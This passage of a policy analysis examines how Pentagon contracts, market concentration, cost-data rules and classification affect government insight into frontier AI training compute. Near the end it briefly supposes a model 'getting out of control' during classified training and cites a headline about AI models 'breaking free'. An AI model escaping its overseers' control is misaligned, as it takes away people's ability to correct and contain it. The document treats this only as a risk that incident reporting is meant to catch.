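Under the 2025 agreements, the Pentagon may give the companies data for testing models on military tasks, along with briefings on operations and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", according to The Intercept. Whether this information has changed any civilian model is not documented.

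### How concentrated the contracts are

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. The scale runs from near zero to 10,000, and the US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Of the money the government had committed under JWCC, Amazon had 55%, Microsoft 28%, and Google and Oracle 17% between them. If those two had equal shares, that gives

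55² + 28² + 8.5² + 8.5² ≈ 3,950

Any other split would give a higher result. The same four companies and IBM hold the intelligence agencies' main cloud contract, and all four are among the eight companies in the May announcement. These figures and lists cover military purchasing, not the hosting of frontier training.

The arguments about concentration combine documented facts with inferences:

| Claim | Documented | Inferred |
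|---|---|---|
| A few companies could answer most questions | Four hold JWCC, and eight have agreements for classified AI | Their records cover most large American training runs |
| The Pentagon can demand reports as a customer | Congress has ordered security terms for AI contractors, and four developers agreed to brief the Pentagon | It could extend those terms to civilian training compute |
| The government can't easily punish suppliers it needs | The Pentagon relied on one model for classified work and took months to replace it | It would go easy on a supplier that broke a reporting rule |
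| Providers have reasons to protect developers | Some invest in developers or build models themselves | They would misreport a customer's compute |
| Classification keeps information in one agency | The government has redacted contracts, and a senator complains that Congress lacks the terms | The Pentagon holds compute figures that regulators want |

Toh and Ayoub offer some of the best evidence on concentration in military AI, but they study spending, influence and safeguards. They don't directly test whether concentration affects how much officials know about training, which would require comparing cases with few suppliers to cases with many.

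### What the Pentagon could demand as a customer

The Pentagon already gets some information in advance. Under the 2025 agreements, the four developers promised to brief officials on their models' performance, "projections of future trends", and risks from models they expected to release soon. Officials could therefore hear about an important model before the public did. But the published descriptions of the agreements don't mention chips or FLOP, so a developer could meet the terms without revealing the size of a training run.

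Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Her objection is strong for risk forecasts, which are hard to check, but weaker for training compute, because a cloud provider's bill can reveal a false figure if the provider is independent of the developer.

Congress can use military purchasing to impose further duties. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. These will apply to companies that develop or host AI for the department, and will cover a model's parameters and the data and software used to develop it. The requirements are meant to prevent theft and tampering, but an auditor checking the security of training systems would be examining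 the machines that hold developers' training records.

Another proposal came closer to a reporting duty. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that the bill would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The bill concerns commercial models already in use, so it would have to be broadened to cover training runs.

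The companies already have security clearances and accredited buildings, which would help with sensitive answers. Employees who handle commercial customers' bills may not have clearances, but they wouldn't need them to report ordinary chip-hours.

The Pentagon's spending gives it less bargaining power over AI developers than the amount suggests. Each 2025 agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, which is less than 0.05% of the $517 billion in computing deals that Anthropic signed over 11 months. A developer that disliked a reporting clause could afford to lose the contract, although it might fear other consequences of a dispute with the government.

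The Pentagon has also given up some of its usual rights to cost data. Suppliers must certify their costs on many large contracts that lack enough price competition, and for a training contract these would normally include computing. An official who knew the price per chip-hour could then estimate the total amount of computing. But the 2025 agreements used a type of contract that Congress exempted from this rule to attract companies new to defence work. Even where the rule applies, suppliers can split contracts to stay below its $10 million threshold. Toh and Ayoub cite TransDigm, a maker of spare parts, which used smaller contracts to avoid providing certified cost data in 95% of cases between 2017 and 2019. Suppliers could avoid a reporting clause based on contract value in the same way.

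### Dependence on the companies

In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called its reliance on a single model a mistake. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic more than six months earlier, after the company insisted on limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the months after the break, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, despite Hegseth's ban.

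The episode also suggests that the government keeps some power over a supplier it depends on. The Pentagon declared its only supplier of this kind a supply-chain risk, though a federal judge overturned that decision in August and a second case was still open in September. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so it could certainly demand a count of chip-hours.

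Dependence on a supplier seems more likely to weaken routine enforcement. The Pentagon confronted Anthropic over terms it wanted changed for its own purposes, but if a civilian regulator complained about late or inaccurate compute reports, defence officials might ask it not to disrupt the supplier. The accounts by Toh and Ayoub, Vincent and The Intercept document no such case, so this remains an inference, though a plausible one.

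Personal ties add to the risk. In 2025 the Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they will play no part in its contracts with the private sector, but Toh and Ayoub note that the executives' general advice could increase demand for their companies' products.

### Providers with a stake in developers

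Cloud providers have large financial ties to AI developers. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft said it held about 27% of the company. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024, and Google has also invested in Anthropic. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, has invested in Reflection, and both companies are on the Pentagon's list of suppliers.

Heim and colleagues' warning about collusion on false reports applies to providers that own part of a developer. A provider that competes with a developer has the opposite incentive. Google hosts Anthropic while building its own Gemini models, so it might report a large Anthropic run promptly but be less forthcoming about its own. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, which gives it conflicting incentives when reporting Anthropic's runs.

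These incentives are documented, but there is no record of whether they have changed any report. Requiring every provider to report the same fixed list of measurements would leave less room for favouritism than requiring them to report suspicions. The Pentagon is poorly placed to provide the outside scrutiny that Heim and colleagues proposed, because it wants the same companies to deliver new models quickly.

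### Passing information to regulators and Congress

The Pentagon may share much of what it learns with civilian regulators. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, officials in another agency can see secret material if they have a clearance, have signed a secrecy agreement and need the information for government work. An agency can usually pass the material on without asking the agency that classified it, unless that agency has required its consent. A cleared official at BIS could therefore receive the details of a classified training run. The official couldn't publish those details or show them to uncleared colleagues, which would make them much less useful for enforcement.

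The amount of compute used in a civilian training run would normally be a trade secret rather than a military secret. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's confidential information unless the law authorises it. An agreement between the Pentagon and a civilian agency might not be enough to authorise sharing the figure, particularly if the developer had supplied it for a narrow purpose. It would be safest for Congress to name the civilian agency that may receive the figure, or for the Pentagon to name it in its contracts.

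The annual defence bills for 2027 could help a little. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers' versions would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government use technical material from a contractor for its own purposes, which can include sharing it between agencies. The Senate version is narrower and doesn't address subcontractors, which could include a cloud company working for a software supplier. The government gets rights only over what a contract requires the company to deliver.

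A rule that permits sharing doesn't require it. The House version would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents across the Pentagon, including those during development and testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. If a model got out of control during classified training, the programme should record it. A civilian regulator would learn of it only if another rule required the record to be passed on or an official chose to share it.

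Congress has a stronger claim to the information but has had trouble getting it. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had provided no details of its classified AI contracts except that they allow all lawful operational use. She asked for the full terms of all eight agreements. None of her ten questions concerned training compute, so even a complete reply might not have included it. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described safety measures that the White House was secretly developing with companies.

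A legal duty to report would work better than letters. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons, and which weapons are involved. Congress could require a similar classified list of military training runs above a certain size. It could enforce this by restricting officials' travel until they meet set objectives, a method Field found in the Senate's defence bill.

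Anthropic's draft bill, which CNA described in October, would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, and would bar every other department from suspending a model's development. Anthropic has an interest in this after its dispute with the Pentagon. The separation is still sensible, because a military customer shouldn't be able to stop a developer's civilian work over a contract dispute. But if the Pentagon learned of a danger first, Commerce could act only after the Pentagon told it.

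### Adding more contractors

The Pentagon is trying to reduce its dependence on individual companies by buying from more of them. Michael wants several models because the leading one may change every month, and the May announcement promised an architecture that prevents "vendor lock". Having several suppliers should make it easier for the department to insist on reports, because it can threaten to leave one of them. But Warren suspects that the Pentagon used the other suppliers to pressure Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use.

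More contractors also mean more sets of records. If one company trains a military model and another hosts it, neither may have complete records, as with a civilian run divided among several providers. Some records were already split among companies when Anthropic was the Pentagon's only model supplier for classified work, because the military reached its model through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. An official who wanted to know how much computing the model used might have had to ask all three companies.

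The number of suppliers can also overstate how independent they are of one another. Toh and Ayoub point out that several defence start-ups rely on Palantir for key parts of their technology, so Palantir benefits even when they win the contract. Likewise, a new AI developer could win a Pentagon contract and then rent its chips from Amazon. The Pentagon would have another model to choose from, but it would still depend on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon would still hold the billing records.

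Scattered records are a problem mainly if they go to different offices in different forms. Officials would have a clearer picture if eight contractors sent one office the same short report, listing the chips, hours, dates and host of each large run, than if four contractors reported to dozens of military buyers in their own ways. With a shared report, adding contractors would barely reduce what the Pentagon can see, since officials would only have a few more reports to read. An auditor with access to the classified contracts could test the effect of adding suppliers directly, by comparing what officials knew about training before and after the Pentagon moved from one model supplier to several.
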